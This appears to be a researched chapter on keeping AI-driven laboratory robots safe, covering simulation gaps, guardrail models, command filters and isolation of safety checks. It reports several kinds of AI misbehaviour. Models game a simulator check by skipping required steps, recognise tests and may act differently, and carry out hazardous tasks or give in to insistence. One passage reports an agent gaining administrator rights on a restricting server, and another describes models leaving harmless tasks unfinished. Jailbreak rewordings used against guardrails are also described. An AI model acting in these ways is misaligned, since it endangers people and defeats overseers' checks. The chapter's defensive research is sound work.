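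Adding a second model to check the first may not help much if both rely on the same camera. Li and colleagues report that misleading text shown beside camera images made several models worse at judging a robot's progress, though they found no study of how text in the scene itself affects judgments of task outcomes. A different kind of sensor gives a more independent check. A scale under the rack can confirm that a full vial has arrived, and a sign in front of the camera won't change its reading. But the scale cannot distinguish acid from water, so the laboratory would still need reliable labels and records.

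### Simulators as a substitute

A simulator offers a robot much of what a sandbox offers software. The robot can spill simulated acid without hurting anyone, and staff can reset the scene and try again. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular machine or place, often updated with live data from the original. Wang and colleagues accept that simulation meets part of the need for a sandbox but does not cover the world in which the robot will eventually work. The containment lasts only as long as the trial, because the same program can spill real acid once it controls the real arm.

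Simulation is good at finding mistakes cheaply. In one study cited by Li and colleagues, a manufacturer's simulator for industrial robots exposed a wrong release height and unreachable targets that checks of the program text had missed. Singh and colleagues describe how engineers can then replace the simulated parts in stages. The engineers first run the robot's actual software in the simulated world, which reveals faults in how the programs work together. Next they connect real controllers or other hardware to check whether commands arrive on time. Finally, the robot works under real conditions in a supervised trial, with restricted authority.

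Each stage provides evidence that the previous one could not, but it also carries more risk. A delayed message that only corrupts a simulated robot's state can reach a powered motor once engineers connect the hardware. A digital twin with a live link to the laboratory also needs protection, because an attacker might use the link to reach the real equipment.

A pass in the simulator can be wrong. Li and colleagues describe an audit of seven simulation benchmarks that found 22 bugs. One scoring program counted a bottle as placed in a bin when the robot had knocked it off the table. In another study, GPT-4 wrote scripts for a liquid-handling robot and revised them whenever the manufacturer's simulator reported an error. For one longer procedure, it eliminated the errors by avoiding the operations that caused them. Staff who checked only whether the script passed the simulator would have approved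 an experiment that didn't follow the instructions.

### How far simulated and real trials differ

Hickok's comparison is useful because he tested the same five systems on 45 matching layouts in simulation and on a real arm. He built the simulation from a scan of a real room and models of household objects. None of the systems had trained on real data from his setup. All five did better in simulation, by between 9 and 31 percentage points. In 57 pairs of attempts the system succeeded only in simulation, and in 10 it succeeded only on the real arm. One cause was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm displaced it more easily.

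Errors in the other direction are also common. *SimFoundry* (2026), which describes a system for generating simulated scenes, and *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark for general-purpose robot models, report tasks that a model did well in reality but badly in simulation.

| Source | Task and system | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickok | Moving household objects, GPT-6.1 Sol with a separate grasping model | 84% | 64% |
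| Hickok | The same layouts, GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| ReSkill, cited by Li and colleagues | Eight tasks, programs developed in rebuilt scenes | 90% | 78% |
| *SimFoundry* | Stacking dishes, π0 | 34% | 100% |
| *X2Real* | Putting glasses on a shelf, Wall-oss-0.5 | 0% | 70% |

A simulator that makes tasks harder than they really are can hide risks, though less obviously than one that makes them easier. If the simulated robot never gets the glasses onto the shelf, staff learn nothing about what it might knock over afterwards. A laboratory therefore can't make its simulation safe to rely on just by making every task harder.

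Simulators are more reliable for comparing systems. Hickok's five systems finished in the same order in both settings. *DREAM* (2026), which rebuilds real scenes in simulation, also preserved the order of three types of robot model on two tasks, although simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points lower than real success. A laboratory could use such a simulator to choose between two models, but not to estimate how often the chosen one will drop a vial. These comparisons measure task success, and a simulator that ranks models correctly by success may not rank them correctly by the harm they do.

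Contact is one of the hardest things to simulate, because small differences in friction, weight or the softness of a gripper can determine whether an object slips. Some newer simulators are learned models that generate video of what might happen next, but Singh and colleagues warn that such video can look convincing and still get the physics of contact wrong. Recordings of real events can also mislead. Li and colleagues cite a study of robotic endoscopy in which a control method looked promising when researchers replayed recorded data. On the physical system, all 16 insertion attempts failed and ended in an emergency stop. A coding agent then revised the method using results from physical trials, and successes rose from 2 to 17 in 21 attempts over four versions. The physical trials supplied information that the recordings lacked, but someone had to make sure that failures during the trials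 would be safe.

### Systems that recognise a test

An AI system may also cause the gap by recognising a test and behaving differently. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared language models in traditional safety tests with the same kind of models in ordinary use. Signs that a model recognised an evaluation were roughly 100 to 1,000 times more frequent in traditional alignment tests than in ordinary use. In tests designed to resemble real use, these signs were within 2.6 times the ordinary rate, and the awareness appeared to affect the model's decisions less often.

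That study did not involve robots, and realistic tests may be harder to build for them. A text conversation in a test can look just like a real one, but a simulated laboratory may have odd shadows or liquids that move unnaturally, and these flaws could reveal the test. This risk matters little for many accidents, since a model that misjudges distances will probably do so whether or not it suspects a test. It matters much more for a system that works against its limits, because the system could behave well in the simulator and misbehave only when it controls a real arm.

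The laboratory can limit the harm from mistakes by making the first real trials nearly as harmless as the simulated ones. It could fill the vials with water, keep people out of the room and run the robot slowly. Staff would then see how the robot handles real glass and real delays before they give it acid. A system that recognised the water trial as a test could still behave differently later, so the laboratory would need to keep other safeguards in place after the trials end.

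## Guardrail models that judge a robot's instructions and plans

Trials with water can show whether the robot grips a vial firmly, but not whether it will refuse when a busy colleague asks it to pour a beaker of bleach into a beaker of acid. The laboratory might hope that its planner will refuse, because chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests. If the planner doesn't, a guardrail model could still catch the mistake before the robot pours.

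### Refusals in chat and on a robot

In a chat, the wording of a request usually shows whether it is harmful, and a developer can train a model never to write a bomb recipe, whoever asks. Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue* that a robot also has to judge its surroundings, because the same movement can be safe in one place and harmful in another. In *Beyond alignment* (2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues at Oxford, the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon conclude that AI-enabled robots need layered, context-aware guardrails because people can trick the robots into unsafe actions.

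Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, measured how well models' refusals in chat carry over to controlling a robot when nobody is trying to trick them. They gave seven frontier models five harmful tasks, first as text requests and then as instructions to a two-armed robot. One task was openly violent. The others, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster, were dangerous only because of the objects involved. The models refused 73% of the text requests but 19% of the tasks when they controlled a simulated robot's grippers from camera images. On a real robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of the tasks on the real robot.

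Failure to recognize objects only partly explains why the models refuse so rarely. When Sun and colleagues told the models in the simulation what the objects were, the refusal rate was still only 18%. On the real robot, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on containers of bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials, and tried to pour them together in 18 of those 21.

*SayDo*, whose instructions all sound harmless, has more mixed results. It presents each task in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. In every setting, the model gets the information that reveals the hazard. Across six models, the share of attempts that ended in the hazardous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% on the simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The three closed models showed no measurable change, and GPT-6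 Astra did not exceed 10% in any setting.

Yet in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026), the same GPT-6 Astra refused none of 15 hazardous trials on a real robot arm. The software around the model may explain the difference. In *SayDo*, the model could speak to the operator and stop whenever it chose. In Grover's trials, every reply had to be the next movement towards the user's goal, and the model could stop only by using an option meant for goals that could not be achieved. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, a laboratory that changes the program connecting a model to its robot could stop the model from refusing hazardous tasks.

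In 73% of the unsafe *SayDo* attempts, the model pointed out the hazard before acting anyway. If a model declined, a scripted operator insisted up to three times without adding any information about the hazard, and 41% of all unsafe actions followed such insistence. On the simulated arm, Claude Fable 5.2 obeyed the original hazardous instruction in only 2 of 220 attempts but gave in to the operator's insistence in 54 more. The GPT models never gave in, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks on the arm unfinished, partly because they stopped to ask where to dispose of harmless liquids.

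The closed models' results suggest that better training may narrow these gaps. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that training still cannot replace an external check, because without one, nothing stops an unsafe command from reaching the motors when the training fails in an unfamiliar situation.

### What a guardrail model receives and does

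A guardrail can check the robot's work at three points. Before planning, it receives the instruction and perhaps a camera image. After planning, it receives the full list of steps. During the work, it receives each action just before the robot carries it out.

Suppose a researcher asks a robot to take the blue bottle to bench 3. The instruction by itself is harmless. Checking the plan may reveal that the bottle contains ethanol and that a burner is lit on bench 3. A check just before the last movement may reveal that someone has leaned across the bench. Later checks have more information but leave less time to respond, and by then the robot may already be holding an open bottle in the middle of the room.

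Some guardrails apply fixed rules, while others use a learned model's verdict or have several models debate the request. Grover tested a very simple model-based guardrail that uses the planner's own model. Before the first movement, a separate prompt checks whether the model would carry out the instruction, and a "no" keeps the robot from moving. GPT-6 Astra declined all 15 hazardous instructions that it had previously attempted on the arm, and accepted all 15 harmless ones. While controlling the arm, it had mentioned the harm in only 3 of 464 replies.

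That result is promising for a check that needs only one extra call to the model. But with 15 trials, the true miss rate could be as high as about 20%. Grover also ran the check on saved images, not on a moving robot. Every instruction named both the dangerous object and the place where it could hurt a child or a pet, so these cases were easier than the ethanol on its way to bench 3.

*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) reports that general-purpose text guardrails miss most prompts written to trick robots, partly because they react to surface keywords. The robot's vision-language-action model is unlikely to catch what they miss. The same paper cites a test, HazardArena, in which such models received pairs of tasks that required the same movement, one safe and one unsafe, and carried out both.

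When a guardrail finds a danger, it can stop the robot, ask a person, or send the plan back with an explanation so that the planner can find a safer way. Sending the plan back keeps the robot more useful, but only if a safer way exists and the planner takes it. In *SayDo*, the models on the simulated arm completed the task safely in 29% of attempts when the scene offered a safe alternative. If the guardrail asks a person, that person may say yes without understanding the danger. *SayDo* suggests requiring anyone who overrides a refusal to acknowledge the specific hazard. In the laboratory, the technician would have to confirm "this beaker contains bleach" instead of just pressing "continue".

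### Written rules and the ASIMOV benchmark

Many guardrails need a written statement of what counts as unsafe. In 2024 Google DeepMind gave its AutoRT system, which proposed tasks for a fleet of robots, a "robot constitution" that ruled out tasks involving people, animals, other living things or sharp objects. Broad rules like these are easy to apply, but in a laboratory they would ban scalpels and bacterial cultures. A narrower rule, such as "never hand someone a blade point first", allows the lab work but covers only the danger its author thought of.

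Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in 2025, tests whether models can make such judgements. Some of its scenarios come from hospital reports of injuries. Google DeepMind also had models write constitutions and amend them when a new case showed that a rule was too broad or too narrow. These rules matched people's judgements better than rules written by hand.

ASIMOV tests how well models judge whether a situation is safe for a robot, but no robot carries out any task. Grover's trials showed that a model can recognise a danger when asked and still attempt the harmful task when it controls the arm. A good ASIMOV score is therefore better evidence that a model would make a useful guardrail than evidence that it would control a robot safely.

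### RoboGuard

RoboGuard, which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon published in March 2025, combines a language model with exact checking. It works in four steps.

1. People write general safety rules, for example "keep flammable liquids away from flames".
2. A language model receives these rules and a map of the robot's surroundings, and writes logical constraints for that particular scene. It never receives the user's instruction, so an instruction worded to mislead the planner cannot mislead this model directly.
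3. A fixed program checks the planner's proposed steps against the constraints.
4. If the plan breaks a constraint, the program looks for a plan that satisfies all of them and departs as little as possible from what the user wanted.

The constraints use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. Suppose the map lists bottle 7 as ethanol and shows a lit burner on bench 3. The general rule then becomes

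G (holding bottle 7 → not at bench 3)

where G means "at every moment" and the arrow means "if … then". The planner proposes to pick up bottle 7, stop at bench 3 to photograph a gauge, and deliver the bottle to bench 5. The first step makes "holding bottle 7" true, so the second step breaks the constraint. A corrected plan photographs the gauge first, then fetches the bottle and takes it to bench 5. The robot does everything the researcher asked for, in a safer order. If she had asked for the ethanol to go to bench 3 itself, no safe plan could have satisfied her, and the robot would have had to leave the bottle elsewhere or stop.

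The checking step is exact, so any errors come from its inputs. If nobody wrote a rule about flames, no constraint will mention the burner. If the map lists bottle 7 as water, the program will approve the original plan. The language model may also translate a rule badly. The constraints in this example are about places and objects, so they would not prevent the robot from swinging the bottle too fast. Fixed numerical limits on its motion should be used for that.

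RoboGuard's developers tested it in simulation and on a real wheeled robot against instructions written to defeat the planner's safeguards. They reported that the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out fell from 92% to below 2.5%, with no loss of performance on safe plans.

### EMBGuard

*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model to make the judgement itself. EMBGuard receives a camera image and one proposed action in words. It outputs whether the action is risky, which of seven kinds of risk is involved (such as fire, cuts or chemical exposure), and what in the scene causes it. In one example, where a power strip lies below a potted plant, moving the power strip is safe but watering the plant is not.

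To teach this distinction, the researchers produced about 15,100 pairs of images and actions. They started with a dangerous combination, then varied it by adding a second hazard, choosing an action that avoided the hazard, or removing the hazard so that the original action became safe. AI systems generated all the training images. The two versions of EMBGuard have 2 billion and 4 billion parameters, small enough to produce a verdict in 0.5 to 0.7 seconds on one graphics card.

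Choi and colleagues tested EMBGuard on 329 real photographs, with risky and safe cases roughly balanced. The larger version judged 54.3% correctly, and the best model in the comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 58.4% correctly. EMBGuard is competitive with much larger models, as the paper claims, but random guessing would score about 50%. On a smaller sample, people scored 85.6% and the larger EMBGuard 50.5%. The big models were especially prone to false alarms, and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 83.3% of the safe cases as risky. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

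A guardrail model's explanation matters as well as its verdict, because a planner that is told the floor is slippery when the hazard is a live cable may fetch a mop. Planning models given a correct account of both the kind of risk and its cause chose a suitable precaution 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.4% when both parts were wrong.

EMBGuard cannot judge dangers outside the camera's view. It also needs actions described in words, so it cannot check the joint movements that a vision-language-action model produces. The researchers did not test it on a physical robot.

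EMBGuard's contribution is its training data, which distinguishes the presence of a hazard from an action that sets it off. The paper presents EMBGuard as the first guardrail designed for embodied agents, but RoboGuard, which it does not cite, appeared 14 months earlier. EMBGuard was not the first learned model to do this job either. Pinpoint, which screens text for embodied agents, dates from April 2025, and HomeGuard, which also uses images, appeared two months before EMBGuard.

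### A comparison of six guardrails

Developers usually test guardrails on tasks they choose themselves, so their figures are hard to compare. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues, who did not develop Thea, attached six guardrails in turn to the same simulated household robot. They used 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones, and reworded the unsafe ones with five known methods for getting past a model's safeguards. They ran every test with two planners, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2.

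The table shows results for the text-only version of each guardrail. The harm column shows how often the unsafe outcome happened in the simulator. The false alarms are from the tests with DeepSeek-V3.2, and the checking times are from safe tasks with GPT-4o.

| Guardrail | How it decides | Harm with GPT-4o / DeepSeek | Safe instructions blocked | Checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48% / 42% | – | – |
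| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Learned model checks the instruction | 20% / 18% | 3% | Under 1 s |
| EMBGuard | Learned model checks the instruction | 20% / 17% | 18% | Under 1 s |
| MADRA | Several models debate the instruction | 13% / 25% | 6% | 9.7 s |
| RoboGuard | Logical constraints on the plan | 24% / 24% | 3% | 7.6 s |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules for each action | 36% / 32% | 4% | Almost none |
| RoboSafe | A language model applies rules to each action | 6% / 15% | 75% | 22.8 s |

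Every guardrail reduced harm, but Wang and colleagues conclude that none is best in all settings. RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but with GPT-4o it blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11% of the safe tasks, compared with 65% without a guardrail. AgentSpec hardly interfered with safe tasks but failed to prevent most of the harm. Llama Guard ranked first on the average of the five measures, but that average gives blocking a safe task as much weight as allowing harm, and a laboratory that handles acid would weigh them differently.

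RoboGuard's 24% is far above the under 2.5% that its developers reported. The two tests used different robots, tasks and attacks, and RoboGuard's success depends on having rules that suit the setting. With GPT-4o, it also appeared to let 82% of the unsafe instructions pass, although harm fell by half. The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted an instruction as passed when RoboGuard corrected the plan without stopping the robot.

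Giving the learned guardrails a camera image made them worse. With GPT-4o, the share of unsafe instructions that EMBGuard missed before planning rose from 33% to 64%. Wang and colleagues suggest that an image full of ordinary household objects weakens the warning signs in the text. However, these attacks worked through the wording of the instruction, which favours guardrails that focus on text. When the danger is a burner that nobody mentioned, a guardrail without images or records cannot detect it.

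Timing involved a similar tradeoff. Checks on the instruction stopped a dangerous task almost at once, while checks on individual actions often took effect only after the robot had carried out part of the plan. The slower guardrails could also delay safe tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the average safe task took about 15 times as long under RoboGuard and about 20 times as long under RoboSafe.

A newer paper, *LEASH* (2026), reports that combining safety gates with a shared safety policy reduced hazards with every planner tested while preserving task success, in 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. These results, too, come from the developers' own tests. The tests also showed a difference between simulation and the physical robot, which the paper calls the "Human-Presence Gap". This is a reason for caution in a laboratory where people walk about.

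### What the errors cost

Error rates that look small can cause serious problems when a robot works all day. Suppose the laboratory's robots carry out 10,000 actions a day, 10 of which would be dangerous, and a guardrail raises false alarms on 1% of the harmless actions and misses 5% of the dangerous ones. It would stop the robots unnecessarily about 100 times a day (0.01 × 9,990) and let through one dangerous action every two days on average (0.05 × 10 = 0.5 a day). Both error rates are lower than most of those in the comparison, although that study counted whole instructions instead of single actions.

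The false alarms also make the guardrail less safe. It catches 9.5 dangerous actions a day on average, so only about one alarm in twelve is genuine. At two minutes each, checking the alarms would take a technician more than three and a half hours a day. A tired technician will start approving actions without looking. If she approves one in five of the dangerous actions the guardrail catches, another 1.9 a day go ahead, nearly four times as many as the guardrail misses by itself.

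A stricter setting would catch more dangerous actions but stop the robots more often, as RoboSafe did. The laboratory could instead send fewer harmless actions to the guardrail. If only 500 of the 10,000 actions involve hazardous materials, and all 10 dangerous ones are among them, checking only those 500 would cut false alarms from 100 a day to about 5 without missing any more dangerous actions. This works only if the list of hazardous materials is complete and the beakers are labelled correctly, because the guardrail would not check actions involving a hazardous material labelled as harmless.

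The 5% miss rate is also an average over ordinary mistakes. If a planner can reword and resubmit a rejected plan, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, the planner has a better than even chance of getting a plan approved within 14 attempts. A planner that learns from each rejection would probably need fewer. The laboratory can limit this by letting the planner revise a plan once and calling a person after a second rejection.

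## Filters that limit the commands sent to the actuators

A command filter checks only numbers, such as the commanded speed and the measured distance between the robot and a wall, against a stated limit. It doesn't use the AI model's description of its plan, so rewording the plan can't get a command past the filter, though it may get the plan past a guardrail model.

Nobody can check what a vision-language-action model with billions of parameters will do in every room it might enter, but engineers who write a filter only have to show that the filter's output respects the limit whatever command it receives. The filter may be simple enough for them to prove this, and the proof would also cover commands that no test has produced.

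### A backup controller and a switching rule

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s for process control, gives one machine two controllers. The advanced controller does the job well but nobody has verified it, while the backup is simple enough to verify. A monitoring program switches from the advanced controller to the backup when the machine is about to enter a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

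According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers using the original design certify the backup and the switching rule in advance. The design suits AI models because the advanced controller can remain uncertified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to machines controlled by large general-purpose models and points out that the backup need not be able to do the model's work. On the laboratory robot, the backup might only brake and hold the arm still.

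It is hard to decide when the program should switch to the backup. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s and can slow down by 1 m/s every second, so it needs 0.5 m to stop. If the monitoring program checks ten times a second, the robot may travel another 0.1 m before the backup takes over. The program therefore has to switch at least 0.6 m from an obstacle. If it waits until 0.4 m, the verified backup cannot prevent the collision. If it switches at 3 m, a robot in a crowded laboratory will hardly ever move. In the 2022 study, the program calculates every position that the vehicle could reach in the next few moments and switches if any of them overlaps with an obstacle or with the positions that another vehicle could reach.

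Engineers may not need to verify the backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the backup's proposed movements while the machine is running. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that a system of this kind can always return to the last safe path it calculated. Mehmood and colleagues proved that their design prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

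Someone also has to decide when the advanced controller may take over again. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that in the traditional design the backup stays in control forever. Their version hands control back to the neural network and retrains it after its mistakes. This keeps the machine working, but the retrained network is no longer the one that staff tested.

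### Shields for systems that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward, so it will sometimes try bad actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) adds a program called a shield to keep the learner from breaking stated rules. People write the rules in temporal logic, a notation RoboGuard also uses, and an algorithm builds the shield from these rules and a simplified model of the surroundings. The shield checks each action, whereas RoboGuard checks a whole plan before the robot starts.

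A shield has to block actions that would make breaking a rule unavoidable later, as well as actions that break it immediately. Suppose a rule forbids the robot to enter the solvent store while someone is inside. A shield that checked only the robot's current position would let it speed up towards the open door until it could no longer stop in time.

Because the shield doesn't use the learner's internal workings, the laboratory could replace the AI model and keep the shield. In most of the paper's experiments, the shield also helped the learner perform better. But the method needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations, and the paper argues that no method can avoid this. A learner that has always had a shield may never learn to avoid the actions the shield blocks, so removing the shield later could be dangerous.

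### Control barrier functions

Switching gives the AI model either full control or none. A control barrier function allows a more gradual response, in which the filter changes a command only as much as safety requires. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory. Let x be the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, and let h(x) be its safety margin. The safe set contains every state in which

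h(x) ≥ 0

To keep the machine in this set, the filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The function α increases with the margin and is zero when the margin is zero. The margin may therefore shrink, but only more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero. Some earlier methods did not let the margin shrink anywhere, which would have kept a robot from approaching a wall.

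The AI model asks for a command u<sub>model</sub>, and the filter sends the command u that solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u<sub>model</sub>‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

The rate dh/dt depends on u. If the model's command satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter sends the closest command that satisfies the condition.

Suppose the laboratory robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall. If d is its distance from the wall in metres, the margin is h = d − 0.5. Driving straight at the wall at speed v shrinks the margin at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.5). If α is 1 per second and the true distance is 1.0 m, the maximum speed is 1 × (1.0 − 0.5) = 0.5 m/s.

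If the model commands 1.2 m/s, the filter sends 0.5 m/s. A command of 0.3 m/s goes through unchanged, as does a command to reverse. The cap falls to 0.25 m/s at 0.75 m from the wall and to 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m. Even if the model keeps commanding full speed, the robot slows down smoothly and comes to rest 0.5 m from the wall. If something pushes it to 0.4 m, the margin is negative and the filter makes it back away at 0.1 m/s or more.

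### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the distance reading is correct. Suppose the wall is glass and the laser scanner reads 0.3 m too far. At a true distance of 1.0 m, it reports 1.3 m, so the cap becomes 0.8 m/s. The robot stops when the scanner reports 0.5 m, which is only 0.2 m from the wall. If the error were 0.6 m, the robot would hit the wall at 0.1 m/s, even though the filter's arithmetic was correct.

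Engineers can allow for an error if they know its maximum size. If it is 0.3 m, they could set the minimum distance to 0.8 m and be sure of a true distance of at least 0.5 m. But the robot would then stop 0.8 m away even when the scanner was accurate, which may be too far to reach a bench. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves a similar, weaker guarantee that a machine subject to disturbances stays within a relaxed version of the original safe set.

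The actuators must also be able to slow the robot as quickly as the cap falls. At 0.5 m/s, this means braking at 0.5 m/s². If an engineer raised α to 5 per second, the cap at 1.0 m would be 2.5 m/s, and the robot would have to brake at 12.5 m/s². This is greater than the acceleration due to gravity, and ordinary wheels on a laboratory floor could not achieve it. Ames and colleagues describe a way to build braking limits into the margin. The engineer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking, and defines h as the smallest margin the machine would reach if it began that manoeuvre now. A robot that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 1 m to stop from 1 m/s, so at 2 m from the wall its margin is 0.5 m. Like Simplex, the filter then relies on always keeping a safe way out available.

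The filter also needs a correct model of how the machine responds to commands. The wall example assumes the filter can set the speed instantly, but a real motor takes time to change speed, and wheels can slip on a wet floor. The proof also assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a real filter recalculates at intervals, and the robot keeps moving between calculations.

Finally, somebody has to write the hazard as a formula, which is easy for a wall and much harder for "do not spill the contents of this bag". *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested a filter that learned its safety margin from examples, using a real robot arm and an open bag. Without a filter, the arm always lifted the bag and spilled it. A filter that either took full control or did nothing hardly let the arm move the bag. The new filter removed the lifting part of the command and let the arm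 slide the bag along the table. Changing commands instead of replacing them had a clear advantage here, but the margin is now a learned judgement of danger and can be wrong in the same ways as a guardrail model.

### Filters on vision-language-action models

Since late 2025, several research groups have put barrier filters between a vision-language-action model and a robot arm without retraining the model. The following three all use π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence.

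*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called AEGIS. At the start of a task, a vision-language model names the object that the robot arm is most likely to hit. A detector finds the object in the camera images, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. The filter then keeps a second ellipsoid, around the gripper, from touching the first. The calculation takes 0.356 milliseconds per step. In simulation, the filter raised the share of attempts without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm knocked fewer objects into its path.

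Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the software identifies the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. In their tests, 31% of attempts still ended in a collision. They attribute this to wrongly identified or misplaced obstacles, ellipsoids that were too small, and parts of the arm that the filter did not guard. They also found that a correction could move the arm into positions that were rare in π0.5's training data, where the model sometimes behaved erratically. Their video shows a real arm avoiding obstacles with AEGIS.

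AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, so the recorded position is wrong if the obstacle moves. KNOWS, the filter presented in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), updates the positions at every step. It uses the internals of the model π0.5 to identify the object the arm is reaching for, and treats everything else as an obstacle. In simulated tests with moving obstacles, the arm hit something in 76% of attempts without a filter, 71% with a filter set once at the start, and 27% with KNOWS (averages over four groups of tasks). The whole process takes 49 milliseconds per step, just within the 50 available at 20 commands a second.

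*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that guards more of the arm. Its five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, but not the elbow or upper arm. The filter updates the hazard's position every fifth step, and its barrier calculation takes at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of steps on an ordinary laptop processor.

| Filter | Guarded parts of the arm | Updates of the obstacle's position | Simulated attempts with a collision, without and with the filter |
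|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Gripper | None after the start | 83% and 31%, obstacles standing still |
| KNOWS | Gripper | Every step | 76% and 27%, obstacles moving |
| Agarwal | Gripper, wrist and forearm | Every fifth step | 66% and 27%, mostly with moving obstacles |

The tests differed, so the last column can't be used to rank the filters. In Agarwal's own comparison, AEGIS had collisions in 36% of attempts and his filter in 27%. His filter left the overall task success rate almost unchanged, at 61% compared with 63%.

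Agarwal also ran the filter on a real SO-101, the low-cost arm that Hickok used, while a person carried a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 attempts without the filter and in 3 of 16 with it. It completed the task 13 times without the filter and 11 with it. The improvement is probably real, but with so few attempts, the true contact rate with the filter could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 46%. A laboratory could accept a contact rate in that range if the hazard were a plastic bottle, but not if it were a person's hand.

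A filter can stop protecting anything without an obvious fault. In 6 of 624 simulated attempts, the vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, so the filter guarded a different object. When no command satisfies all five constraints, Agarwal's filter carries out the AI model's original command and records that it did so, whereas KNOWS makes an emergency stop. Stopping is usually better in a laboratory, because if no command is safe, the arm is already in a dangerous situation.

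### Filters around a whole task

Thea's filter is simpler than a barrier function. It uses the distances to the nearest obstacles in four directions to block or shorten movements of the robot's base when obstacles are close. Wang and colleagues first give these distances to the AI model so that it can plan around the obstacles. The model may take several seconds to decide, so the filter takes a fresh reading just before the robot moves. The system reports a blocked movement to the model as an ordinary failure, and halts after too many failures.

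Thea's developers put rules that the model shouldn't be trusted to follow into code that runs before every tool call. They put advice about a particular tool in its description, which the model reads and may misjudge. A filter that relies on a reading taken before a two-metre movement cannot detect a person who steps out during it, so the robot also needs monitoring while it moves.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, April 2026) proposes putting such monitoring, along with several other controls, into a separate "runtime governance" layer between the agent and the robot. The agent can only request actions from a list of registered skills. For each request, the layer checks whether the skill is permitted in the current setting, then allows it, modifies it, refuses it or refers it to a person. For example, a robot fetching an object among people might be allowed to grasp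 it, but with less force and at a lower speed. A monitor checks for problems while the robot works. If someone comes too close, the monitor pauses the robot and alerts a supervisor. The layer can later resume the task or return the robot to an earlier safe position.

Qin and colleagues tested the proposal only in simulation. It intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely after conditions changed fell from 100% to 22.2%. The layer detected 61.3% of violations that arose during the work, while methods that check only beforehand detected none. The researchers set the monitor's sensitivity themselves, at an average of 60%, so the 61.3% shows what a monitor of that quality could contribute but is little evidence of how many violations the layer would detect on a real robot.

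The paper also proves that no request can reach the robot without passing the checks. This follows almost immediately from the proof's assumption that the robot accepts commands only from the governance layer. Making that assumption true in a real laboratory is harder than proving the conclusion. Even if the assumption holds, the checks may wrongly approve a request, as the 96.2% result shows.

### Keeping the filter out of the AI model's reach

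A planner that can write and run programs might change a filter's settings if both run on the same computer with the same permissions. Even without malice, a coding agent that keeps failing to reach a bench may treat the minimum distance of 0.5 m as a bug and change it. The limit would then depend on the model's judgement again, even though the engineers had proved the original filter correct.

Every command from the AI system to the motors therefore has to pass through the filter. A filter attached only to the vision-language-action model's output would miss any commands that the planner sends directly to the body controller. The safest place for the filter is immediately before the motor controller, which should accept commands only from the filter.

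Running the filter on separate hardware matters more if the AI system may try to get around its limits. Agarwal runs π0.5 and the filter on different processors in one laptop, which is a sensible way to save time and protects well enough against mistakes. But OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights on a server that was supposed to restrict them, and a filter running as an ordinary program on a shared computer could fail in the same way. A small computer that runs only the filter and does not allow network logins gives an agent much less to attack.

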